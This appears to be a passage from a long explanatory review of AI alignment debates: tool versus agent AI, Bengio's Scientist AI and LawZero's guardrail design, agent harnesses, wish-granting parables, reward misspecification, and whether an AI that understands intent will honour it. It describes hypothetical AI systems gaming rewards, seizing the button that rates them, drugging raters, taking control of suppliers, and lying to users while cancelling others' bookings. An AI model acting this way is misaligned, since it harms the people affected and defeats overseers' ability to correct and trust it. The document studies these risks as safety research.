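4. Some competitor will allow all this, and the others will have to follow.

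If these arguments hold, agents are better than tools at both getting things done and answering questions, and a world that tries to use only tools will soon use agents too.

Gwern says that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than to get good advice about a route. This is true of many purchases but not all. A mathematician may want only the proof, and a patient may want a diagnosis but still want to choose the treatment.

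Eric Drexler raised a broader objection in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he pictured advanced AI as many separate services, each with a bounded job. The hospital could then buy one service that drafts rotas and another that messages staff, and neither would pursue the hospital's aims in general. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report, Drexler accepted that someone would eventually build a general agent able to improve itself, but he hoped that people would by then have superintelligent services to defend themselves with.

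Drexler's picture has held up in part, but its weak point is the expectation that hardly anyone would want to join the services together. Bengio and colleagues wrote that by early 2025 the leading companies were focusing on general agents. Genewein and colleagues report that the automation of AI research has begun, whereas the review said that automating every part of it would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that people who can assemble a well-behaved general AI from tools can probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent.

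The premise about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about processes with several steps. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the time for each decision, and the program becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

This can never exceed $1/h$. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can therefore at most double its pace, however fast its software becomes. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern dates this change to about 2007 in "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team. From then on, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

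But approving each action is only one way to control a system. People can also set limits in advance on what a trading program may trade, and the program can then act in microseconds within them. The argument from speed counts against having a person approve each trade, but not against setting these limits. Speed does make it harder for people to intervene when something goes wrong. When the trading firm Knight Capital's software failed, losses could mount faster than people could find the fault.

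The most original premise is that acting improves the answers themselves. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature at which an alloy cracks, and knows only that it lies within a range of 1,024 degrees. A system that chooses each test based on the last result can halve the range every time and finish after ten tests, while one that has to learn from tests at random temperatures needs about a thousand. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which choosing the data reduces the amount needed to reach an error $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

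Gwern gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a practical example. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool, since the agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate.

This use of "action" covers very different things, from choosing the next temperature for a test to ordering the alloy or hiring a laboratory. A builder could let a system choose among 1,024 temperatures and do nothing else, and still get nearly all the benefit. Gwern's proof concerns only performance, and the fact that an agent *could* hold back is no reason to rely on it to do so. His premise supports building systems that choose a great deal about how they learn and compute, but it gives much less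 support to letting them act freely in the world.

Gwern illustrates the pressure of competition with the American military, which had insisted that it would never use fully autonomous drones. By 2019, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. Karnofsky had already answered this argument in 2012. He said that anyone who launches an unsafe agent in a race for power is ignoring ordinary caution and would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy would be security measures to stop such launches. Gwern grants that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Of the four premises, this one has held up best, but it describes what people choose under competitive pressure, which governments can change.

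### Scientist AI: a predictor with no goals

Bengio and colleagues set out in February 2025 to design a system that would stay an answering system as it grew more capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls it Scientist AI and divides it into two parts. A *world model* produces theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In symbols, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, given data $D$, is

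$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, T)$$

where $T$ ranges over the theories. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge's cables will corrode within ten years. One theory of how the alloy reacts to sea air has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 10 percent chance of corrosion. Another has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 90 percent chance. The system should then answer 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.34. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would say 10 percent, and the engineer might order the cables.

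This procedure doesn't require the system to have a preference about what the engineer does next. The training has a single best solution, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues see this as an advantage over current systems, in which they find signs that deception gets worse with scale. They propose using Scientist AI to help scientists, to help build more capable AI safely, and to act as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and other software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit that people had set.

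They do not assume that leaving out goals is enough to keep goals out, and they describe several safeguards against agency that emerges anyway:

- The training objective does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world.
- The system can make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, which removes the reward for a self-fulfilling prediction.
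- It keeps no persistent loop running, inside or outside itself, through which a plan could carry over from one answer to the next.
- A second copy can check whether an answer would influence something like an election, and withhold it.

Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported in June that Bengio had launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. A year later the group released a formal safety case, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises. LawZero calls the danger *implicit agency*, which means goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in the answers. Ordinary training could produce it in two ways. It teaches models to imitate people, who have drives of their own, and it rewards answers that users approve of, with flattery as a mild result.

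To counter imitation, LawZero trains the predictor to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". A web page that calls a drug harmless then counts as evidence that somebody wrote those words, and the predictor has to explain why they did. To keep the predictor from seeking approval, the training never rewards an answer for its effects in the world, which LawZero calls *consequence invariance*. LawZero argues mathematically that serious harm would require many dishonest answers, coordinated over time. The training does not encourage such coordination, and it penalises the inaccurate probabilities that the coordination would need. Under the stated conditions, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is therefore extremely small.

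The conditions still need testing, and LawZero has proposed experiments for this. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale, so the project was still developing its components. The safety case also does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or any larger agent that contains the predictor. The last omission is important because LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions. In its design, separate code that people can audit would handle actions such as searching the web, and a guardrail would withhold risky answers.

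### Answers as actions

Genewein and colleagues doubt that a system can avoid agency by only answering questions. In their view, a chatbot that keeps interacting with a lasting world is already an agent, with pieces of text as its actions. Even if its only goal is accurate prediction, it can improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable, as in the bank run case, or by steering users towards questions with more predictable answers. For example, an oracle that handled questions about rare diseases clumsily and questions about colds very well might end up with more questions about colds and a better average accuracy.

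YouTube is a commercial example of answers that steer people. A list of recommended videos only answers the question of what to watch next. Gwern describes how YouTube moved from a system that predicted the next video to one rewarded for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said in a 2019 talk, "We can really lead the users toward a different state".

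Gwern questions whether even Google Maps, the original example of a tool AI, is only a tool. Its directions change the traffic that it then measures, and Google presumably tests different versions on drivers and keeps the ones that people use more. The program, company and drivers together form a system with a reward and a way to pursue it, even though nobody designed the program as an agent.

These cases fit the DeepMind argument because the score depended on what happened after people read the answer. LawZero's design removes that dependence, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A system's text can change the world even if the system hasn't learned to choose text for its effects.

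It is harder to say whether a predictor would stay that way in commercial use. A company might train ten predictors by LawZero's method and sell the one customers return to most often. The training would not have rewarded any predictor for its effects on customers, but the company would have selected one for those effects. The selection pressure is slight with ten candidates but could become considerable over many rounds of selection and retraining. A proof about the training method alone would not cover this pressure.

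### How chatbots became agents

While researchers argued about whether an answering system might turn into an agent by itself, programmers were turning chatbots into agents on purpose. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening access to its language model GPT-3, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Developers now do this with a *harness*, the ordinary software around a language model that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. A typical harness works in a loop:

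1. It sends the model a task and a description of the commands available, such as opening a file or running a test.
2. The model returns text, part of which is a command in an agreed format.
3. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
4. It sends the longer text back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

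*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle agentic if it has either goal-directed control or access to an environment, such as files, databases or the web. A system with goal-directed control might break a problem into parts, check its partial results and decide when to stop. The model itself still produces only text in either case. A chatbot that only reasons at length about a hard question can have goal-directed control without access to an environment, and many systems in use have both.

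Karnofsky was right that a programmer can separate working out an action from carrying it out. When a model runs in a harness, a fairly short program outside the model carries out the action. A developer can easily leave this step out, as he hoped, but anyone with access to the model can add it just as easily. A developer who trains a model only to answer therefore cannot control what systems it will become part of.

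The speed of AI agents creates pressure to let an answering system act. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described how AI agents had translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Genewein and colleagues list the job among the feats that may soon cost only a few dollars. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Comparing every line with its translation would have meant checking nearly 49,000 lines a day.

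## The wish-granter: why literal requests go wrong

A machine that acts directly on a request gives nobody the chance to read its answer first and notice what the request left out. In the Greek myth, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call his wish an incomplete statement of what he wanted. He did want gold, but he left out the constraint that he still be able to eat.

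In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", an elderly couple use a talisman to wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that their son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. They wish for him to come back, hear knocking at the door, and use their last wish to send the ghost away.

### From magic to machines

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) retold Jacobs's story as a warning about machines that learn. He expected similar disasters wherever people and machines worked towards a purpose that the people had not fully communicated. A bottle factory set to maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner realised that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points at the expense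 of national survival, if the rules of the games didn't count it.

Wiener concluded that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody can step in before it finishes, people had better make certain that it has the purpose they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". In the slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) puts this warning next to King Midas but leaves out the condition that nobody can step in. That condition makes a large difference, because if Midas could have cancelled his wish when the first loaf turned to gold, he would have lost only the loaf.

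In a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained why being able to step in matters. People usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if the two differ. They can't do this if they can't inspect a machine until it has reached its goal. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over before it hit a tree.

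The tales are weaker evidence about the danger of literal-mindedness than they seem, because some of the wish-granters are malicious. The jinni whom a fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights* has already vowed to kill whoever releases him, so wording a wish carefully would not help. The monkey's paw isn't neutral either, since a holy man enchanted it to show that defying fate is foolish. A talisman that only had to produce £200 would seldom do so through a death, because families get such sums far more often in other ways. Testing whether literal-mindedness is dangerous by itself requires a wish-granter without malice.

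### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, did this in 2007 with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It has no mind and understands no language, but it contains a tiny time machine. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The user enters a condition that sensors can check, such as a coin landing heads.
2. Events run forward.
3. If the condition fails, the device resets time, and events run again, perhaps differently.
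4. If the condition holds, the device stops. The user experiences only this last run.

The user's coin therefore always lands heads. In effect, the device draws one future at random from all those in which the condition comes true, in proportion to how likely each was beforehand. For any one way $w$ of fulfilling the condition,

$$P(w \mid \text{condition}) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(w')}$$

where the sum runs over every way of fulfilling it.

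In Yudkowsky's example, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building and wishes for their mother, who is trapped inside, to be out of it. Suppose she can get out in only two ways. Somebody rescues her in 1 future out of 10,000, and the gas main explodes and throws her body out in 1 future out of 1,000. Out of a million futures, the device keeps 100 rescues and 1,000 explosions and discards the rest. Because explosions are ten times as common as rescues, the chance of one, given that she is out, is 1,000/1,100, or about 91 percent, even though the device has no preference for explosions.

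By these figures, the wish still helps the mother if she would otherwise die inside, raising her chance of survival from 0.01 percent to 9 percent. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay hoped they would use the pump if there were no other way to get her out. But the wish makes things worse for everyone else near the building, since it doesn't mention them either.

Yudkowsky's own version is more dangerous, because the user enters a sliding scale instead of a yes-or-no condition. The further the mother gets from the centre of the building, the less likely the device is to reset time. If $r(w)$ is the chance of a reset after outcome $w$, the final probability of $w$ is proportional to $P(w)\,(1-r(w))$. Suppose a rescuer would set her down 30 metres away, and the device keeps 1 in 1,000 of those futures. An explosion would throw her 100 metres, and the device keeps 1 in 100 of those. If the explosion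 was ten times as likely as the rescue without the device, it is now a hundred times as likely, which gives it a probability of about 99 percent.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which almost always resets a future in which the user presses it. In the essay, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. But if users who see the explosion press the button 99 times in 100, only 10 explosions per million futures remain, against 100 rescues. The yes-or-no wish then ends in a rescue 91 percent of the time, and the sliding scale does so half the time. The button is therefore a better safeguard than it appears in the story, unless the scale rewards distance very steeply.

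### Adding conditions

When the wish is changed in the obvious way, to forbid the explosion, the mother in the essay falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. To see what the extra condition achieves, suppose she dies in such a fall in 300 futures per million, and someone brings her out alive but terribly burned in 50. The explosions and safe rescues are as common as before.

| Wish | Explosion | Fatal fall | Terrible burns | Safe rescue |
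|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 69% | 21% | 3% | 7% |
| Out, with no explosion | 0% | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Out, with no explosion and no fall | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Out and alive | 0% | 0% | 33% | 67% |

The word "alive" would rule out everything the two prohibitions do, as well as fatal accidents that nobody had thought of. Yudkowsky similarly points out that the user forbids explosions after foreseeing that one would kill the mother, but the user's objection is to her death. If the user relies on forbidding events, the wish eventually becomes a list of the user's judgments on every possible future.

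Adding conditions to a wish also makes it harder to grant. "Out" comes true in 1,450 futures per million, but "out and alive" in only 150. Yudkowsky's pump breaks down if the wished-for event is too unlikely, and a reader added that it becomes unreliable once the event is about as rare as a faulty sensor reading. If the sensors wrongly report success in 100 futures per million, false reports make up 6 percent of reported successes under the first wish and 40 percent under the second.

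A list of prohibitions covers only the dangers somebody has recognised, as Wiener said of fail-safe devices. People tend to overlook solutions they would never use themselves. Yudkowsky gives an example from biology. Some early researchers argued that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

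### Three kinds of genie and the complexity of value

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds:

- It is safe to tell some genies to do whatever one *should* wish for.
- With others, no wish is safe.
- The rest are not very powerful or intelligent.

He puts the Outcome Pump in the second group. Most machines people have owned belong in the third, which is partly why badly stated purposes have done so little harm. Wiener thought technical limits had long protected people from the full consequences of their folly.

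Yudkowsky's conclusion is that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He means this in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce something, in this case all the judgements a person would make. The description is finite but, he argues, far longer than any wish. Most people would accept the death of the family dog as the price of saving the mother. They might hesitate over a convicted murderer, or over every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, or if she had only eighteen months to live anyway. Nobody can tell in advance which of these judgements will separate a good future from a bad one. A genie that shared all of them would not need a wish. (He added in 2024 that the essay concerns how much a machine would have to value, and not whether it could understand people.)

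A reader replied that the hardest judgements are often the ones where a mistake matters least. A genie asked for a long life might have to choose between 200 years with a 20 percent risk of a painful death and 201 years with a 21 percent risk. The wisher would hardly mind if it chose wrongly, but would mind very much about being turned into a fungal colony, which is easy to rule out. This seems right for a short errand such as a rescue, where "alive, unhurt, and with nobody else harmed" leaves the fugue undecided but still excludes nearly every terrible outcome. The argument is less convincing for a wish about the next hundred years, which could involve far more of a person's values.

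Matthew Barnett raised a different objection in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose builders had a program that reliably rated how good any state of the world is. Human values would be as complex as before, but builders could specify the AI's goal briefly by pointing to the program's output, much as a short link can refer to a long document. Barnett thinks language models are real progress towards such a program.

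Yudkowsky answered that the program would not reduce how much has to end up inside the AI. He added that the rating must take some physical form, such as a person pressing a button, and that an AI could get a high rating by drugging the person or seizing the button. Another reader compared the problem to growing meat from stem cells. A laboratory might have a file that scores any genome for the 500 or so gene variants it needs, but no way to get those variants into a cell.

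These replies shift the argument from how complex values are to how hard it is to give them to a machine. If builders had no influence over a machine's values, they couldn't reliably give it even simple ones. Values that took only 50 bits to describe would turn up by luck about once in $2^{50}$ tries, or roughly a quadrillion. As Yudkowsky says, a short wish is inadequate because values are complex, but that does not rule out passing them on by another method.

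### Variables left out of the objective

Stuart Russell described a version of this problem in terms of optimisation. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he argued that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad.

Suppose a driverless car has to minimise the time of a 30-kilometre trip, and can travel at any speed $v$ up to 200 km/h. The trip takes $30/v$ hours, so the best speed is 200 km/h and the trip takes nine minutes, however frightened the passengers are. If the designers count each extra km/h as equivalent to 0.003 hours of delay, the car minimises

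$$\frac{30}{v} + 0.003\,v$$

and the best speed falls to 100 km/h. The passengers now have an eighteen-minute trip. Noise outside a school is still missing from the objective, and the car will make as much of it as the new speed requires.

Bostrom calls this kind of result *perverse instantiation*. The AI does what people asked, but in a destructive way they did not foresee. *Superintelligence 12* summarises an example in which people ask an AI to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles instead of making them happy. The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial intelligence King Midas problem* describes a robot that is told to cook a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat.

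Russell wrote "often" because some omitted variables have no bearing on the objective. The colour of a car's seats does not affect its speed, so maximising speed does not require changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified conditions that guarantee the problem. In their model, everything a person values competes for limited resources, and the AI keeps improving its score until it can improve no further. If the process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly to gain more of something the objective counts, so it would not have finished.

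Their example is a service that recommends posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, all equally. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. The AI's objective counts only revenue and engagement, since the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the service starts out strong on diversity and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero:

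| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | AI's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI's score rises throughout, while the total value rises at first and then falls below where it began. A designer who judged the system by its early results would think the objective was good. Here the final loss is modest because nothing can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total can end up below any given level if a neglected attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for it.

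A reward can include everything that matters and still go wrong if the weights are slightly off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that if a reward gives even a little credit for a useful intermediate step, the best-scoring behaviour may be to stay at that step. For example, a rescue robot might earn 100 points for each person it saves and 5 points for each minute on the ladder, because its designers wanted to encourage it to climb. If each rescue puts it out of action for the next 50 minutes, rescues earn it at most 2 points a minute, so it scores best by staying on the ladder and saving nobody.

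One might hope to avoid extremes by asking for an ordinary amount of something instead of as much as possible. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that has to keep a factory's output $v$ at 15 widgets, with a utility of $-(v-15)^2$. Its expected utility is

$$-\operatorname{var}(v) - (E(v) - 15)^2$$

A factory that makes 14 or 16 widgets with equal probability has the right average, but a variance of 1, so it scores −1. If the AI could reduce the variance to 0.01 by taking control of its suppliers, it would score −0.01. Although the target is ordinary, the AI gains by taking more control to reach an unusually low variance. On this scale, the gain is less than one point, so even a small penalty for interfering with suppliers would outweigh it, if the designers had thought to include one.

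### How much depends on the device's odds

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the explosion depends on unrealistic odds, because people in burning buildings are rescued much more often than explosions throw them clear. If the chance of a rescue is 1 in 100 and the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000, the plain wish for her to be out leads to a rescue 99.9 percent of the time. With the sliding scale, which favours the explosion tenfold, the figure is still 99 percent. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if the scale favours it more than a thousandfold. The reader concluded that only wishes for very improbable things are unsafe.

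Others answered that the pump draws from the outcomes that physics makes likely, which may be very different from the ones people expect. One guessed that slightly heating the gas in the right place might require less of a coincidence than a fire engine arriving five minutes early. Another thought it would take even less to corrupt the sensor, or to disturb a few neurons so that the firefighters set out sooner or the mother jumped. But that reader also thought this weakened the parable, because if a machine produces bizarre results by drawing from a bizarre distribution, the fault lies with the machine rather than the wish.

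So the parable depends on the prior, and applying it to a real AI requires some idea of what corresponds to the prior in that system. A system that carries out requests in the ways people usually do resembles a pump with favourable odds, and can safely be given quite careless wishes. A system that searches for whatever scores highest resembles a pump with an extremely steep scale. The rarity of a bad outcome then gives no protection, as long as the system can bring it about.

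### Whether a flaw in every wish means that no wish is safe

In arguments about wishes, one person often proposes a goal for an AI, and another describes how the AI could fulfil it and still cause a catastrophe. The first person adds a condition, the second finds a way around it, and this continues until the first gives up. The first person's failure to find a safe goal does not prove that none exists.

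But the game does not establish this pessimistic conclusion, because it shows a flaw in each proposed goal without showing how hard the flaw would be to exploit. Each added condition may remove the easier routes to catastrophe and leave only routes that are beyond the AI's ability or would not be worth it to the AI. The conclusion would follow only if the risk stayed high however many conditions people added. In the example of the burning building, adding conditions raises the chance of a safe rescue from 7 to 22 to 67 percent.

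But those percentages come from a device that draws at random. Suppose one additional future per million leaves the mother alive and unhurt but 200 kilometres away, in a stolen ambulance that has run over three people. With the wish "out and alive", the pump would produce this future less than 1 percent of the time. A machine that maximised her distance from the fire, as long as she was alive, would choose it every time unless it found one where she was even further away. Adding conditions therefore works much better against random accidents than against a machine that searches for the maximum.

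Conditions can still restrain such a search if breaking them is difficult enough or carries a large enough penalty. But the difficulty has to increase with the machine's ability, and conditions strict enough for a very capable machine may also prevent it from doing long-range work that people want. Conditions also only help specify the goal, and getting a trained system to adopt that goal is a further problem.

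The game also assumes that people get only one wish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model a person can end up better off with incomplete objectives by changing them at regular intervals to suit the current state of the world. For instance, the designers of the recommendation service could stop at the second row of the table and give the AI a new objective that included diversity and well-being. They would first have to notice that well-being was falling, which is difficult because well-being is hard to measure. They would also need a system that works slowly enough for them to check on it and that accepts a new objective.

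## Whether a system that understands the wish will honour it

People often object to the literal genie that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what they meant. To outwit everyone who tried to stop it, the machine would have to predict people extremely well, so it could surely work out that someone who asks for happiness doesn't want to be drugged. The objection is stronger with the further claim that the builders could simply tell such a machine to do what they mean, so nobody would need a perfectly worded wish.

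The computer scientist Bill Hibbard took the first step in 2006, in a dispute with Yudkowsky over an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky feared that a powerful enough version would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

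### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned Hibbard's reply into a charge of incoherence. The nanny of the title is an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure, which puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that could do this against everyone's will would know a great deal, including how fallible it is. Its concepts fit the world imprecisely, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
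2. The programmers tell it that they never intended the drip and that a design error must have led it there.
3. A coherent reasoner would treat the protest as evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong, and would think again.
4. The nanny carries on. It therefore acts as if its conclusions could not be wrong, while knowing that they can be.

Loosemore calls the nanny's attitude the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects a machine built this way to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it.

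He also thinks the scenario depends on the AI storing its goal as an explicit statement and maximising expected utility. Nobody had built a generally intelligent machine of this kind. His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy many weak constraints. The goal is then spread across the whole system, so one badly worded statement cannot ruin it. He cited the world's roughly seven billion human beings as working examples of this design.

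Yudkowsky had considered a simpler safeguard, code that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they want. He warned that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI instructed to consult them before acting would do that without asking first. This is a fair answer to the example as described, because only an instruction to obtain approval, rather than just to ask, gives the AI a reason to tamper with the programmers. But the builders could get that difference wrong in the code, which is the kind of mistake Yudkowsky was worried about.

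### Knowing, stating and being moved

Loosemore had been making the argument for some time before his paper. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), answered an earlier version in 2013. His reply is usually remembered for its slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care".

The slogan separates three abilities that usually go together in people: knowing that someone would object, saying so reliably when asked, and being moved by the objection. The booking assistant that cancels other guests' reservations may know that its customer would object but keep quiet or lie about it. Even if it answers honestly when asked, it may still cancel the reservations because the objection doesn't move it.

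People sometimes understand the process that made them and see no reason to adopt its purpose. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017 gives the example of contraception. Natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but people who learn this don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore's paper, applies this to the third step of his argument. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI believes the programmers' protest and understands that they now regard its goal as a mistake. It carries on because nobody built it to want what its programmers want, and it can do so without being certain of anything.

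A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose the nanny's utility function counts only pleasure, and the drip scores 100. After the protest, the nanny is 99.9 percent sure that its programmers meant something else by "happiness". That probability appears nowhere in its calculation, so the drip still scores 100. Now suppose that the function counts whatever the programmers meant, and that the drip is worth 100 if they meant pleasure and −1,000 if they meant something else:

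$$0.001 \times 100 + 0.999 \times (-1000) = -998.9$$

The second nanny has exactly the same beliefs as the first but puts the drip away. Loosemore's third step is true of the second nanny but not the first, and neither contradicts itself, so the charge of incoherence fails. His other point still stands, since a system with no single explicit goal may not behave like the first nanny at all. Logic alone cannot settle that, because it depends on how particular systems work.

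Bensinger also argues that builders can't just tell the machine to do what they mean. They begin with a fairly simple program, the seed, which improves itself until it is far more capable than they are. They have to give the seed a goal when neither they nor it fully understands human values. The finished machine will understand those values, perhaps better than people do, but it will still pursue its original goal because nothing in that goal tells it to switch.

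The builders might add an instruction to adopt better values as soon as the machine understands which values are better. But they have to write this instruction as code too, including a test of which values count as better, and they write the test with the same imperfect understanding. A slightly wrong test leads to slightly wrong values, which could be disastrous in a machine that powerful. The finished machine can't help them write the seed, because it doesn't exist yet. Bensinger accepts that code which reliably made an AI care about its programmers' real intentions would solve the problem, but he denies that this is a shortcut, since writing that code is the problem they started with.

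The premise about timing has aged worst. Bensinger assumed that a machine would get its goal first and learn what people mean by their words much later. Developers of language models work in roughly the opposite order, training a model on an enormous amount of human text before training it to follow instructions. By the time the second stage begins, the model already has some understanding of the words "do what we mean". This removes one obstacle to the obvious fix, but it doesn't show that the later training gives the model the intended goal.

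### The dispute over language models

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this development should change people's minds about part of the older case. He divides that case into two problems. The first is stating what people value, which requires a rating program of the kind discussed under Yudkowsky's essay that judges about as well as an ordinary person. The second is making an AI care about the program's ratings.

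Barnett thinks that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, went a long way towards solving the first problem. It generally gave sensible answers when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, and it generally did what people intended instead of what they had literally typed. He expected that builders would soon be able to use a successor's judgements as an adequate "human value function". It mattered to him that people could get these judgements from the model, because knowledge of right and wrong inside a machine is of little use to its builders if they cannot extract it.

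Barnett supports his account of the older view with MIRI's documents. In 2016 Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic as fictional AI goes, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

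He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI ever thought a superintelligence would fail to understand them. He takes Bensinger's slogan to mean that the genie cares about the objective it was given, and pursues it too faithfully, but doesn't care about the intention behind it. If that is right, a better objective would be worth having, which helps his case.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought that superintelligences would find it hard to model reality accurately. In his 2024 note on the essay about wishes, he likewise denied that the essay was about whether machines could learn what people value. He is right to correct readers who thought the essay predicted stupid machines, but this doesn't answer Barnett, who had said in advance that he was not accusing anyone of that prediction. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had overlooked the difference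 between a machine that has the knowledge somewhere inside it and one that will produce it on request.

One more direct reply is that a rating can be good enough for ordinary questions and still fail when a powerful system searches for whatever gets the highest rating. The failure would be harder to foresee if the standard were a language model's opinion than if it were smiling faces, because nobody can easily work out what the model's opinion implies. GPT-4's good answers to people's questions are weak evidence that its ratings would hold up under such a search, since people don't ask it about the strange outcomes the search would turn up.

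Another reply is that the two sides mean different things by "human values". Barnett means what people say they value when asked. MIRI's writers often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer, which is harder to find out and which no existing text records. Barnett answers that this was an ideal, and that to avoid catastrophe Yudkowsky himself asked only for an AI that would probably not kill everyone. Barnett's argument seems stronger on this point. The essay about wishes also supports him, because it concerns the judgements an ordinary person would make about a burning building.

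How much someone should change their mind depends on where they already thought most of the difficulty lay. One member of MIRI had long said that the "lion's share" lay in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and that choosing the target was the smaller part. Someone who held that view can accept everything Barnett says about the target and remain nearly as worried. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded, though, that the two of them had not expected AI to command language so well before it could match people at science in general. Barnett's evidence should matter much more to readers who had learned from the broom and the burning building that stating the goal was itself a huge obstacle.

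GPT-4 also provides some evidence on the second problem, because it usually acted on what people meant, as well as describing good behaviour when asked. A critic can say that it was too weak to gain anything by acting otherwise. Even then, the slogan needs a small correction, proposed by another reader, to "the genie knows, but *might* not care". Bensinger showed that understanding a wish doesn't guarantee obedience to it, but not that a system trained on human text and human instructions will be disobedient.

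### Limits an agent could find by looking

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) tests how well current AI systems respect what users leave unsaid. It uses 205 short scenarios set on an iPhone, each with a simple request and at least one unstated requirement. An AI agent acts on the phone one step at a time, for up to 50 steps, while a language model simulates the phone and reports what each action does. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement on a list it never sees.

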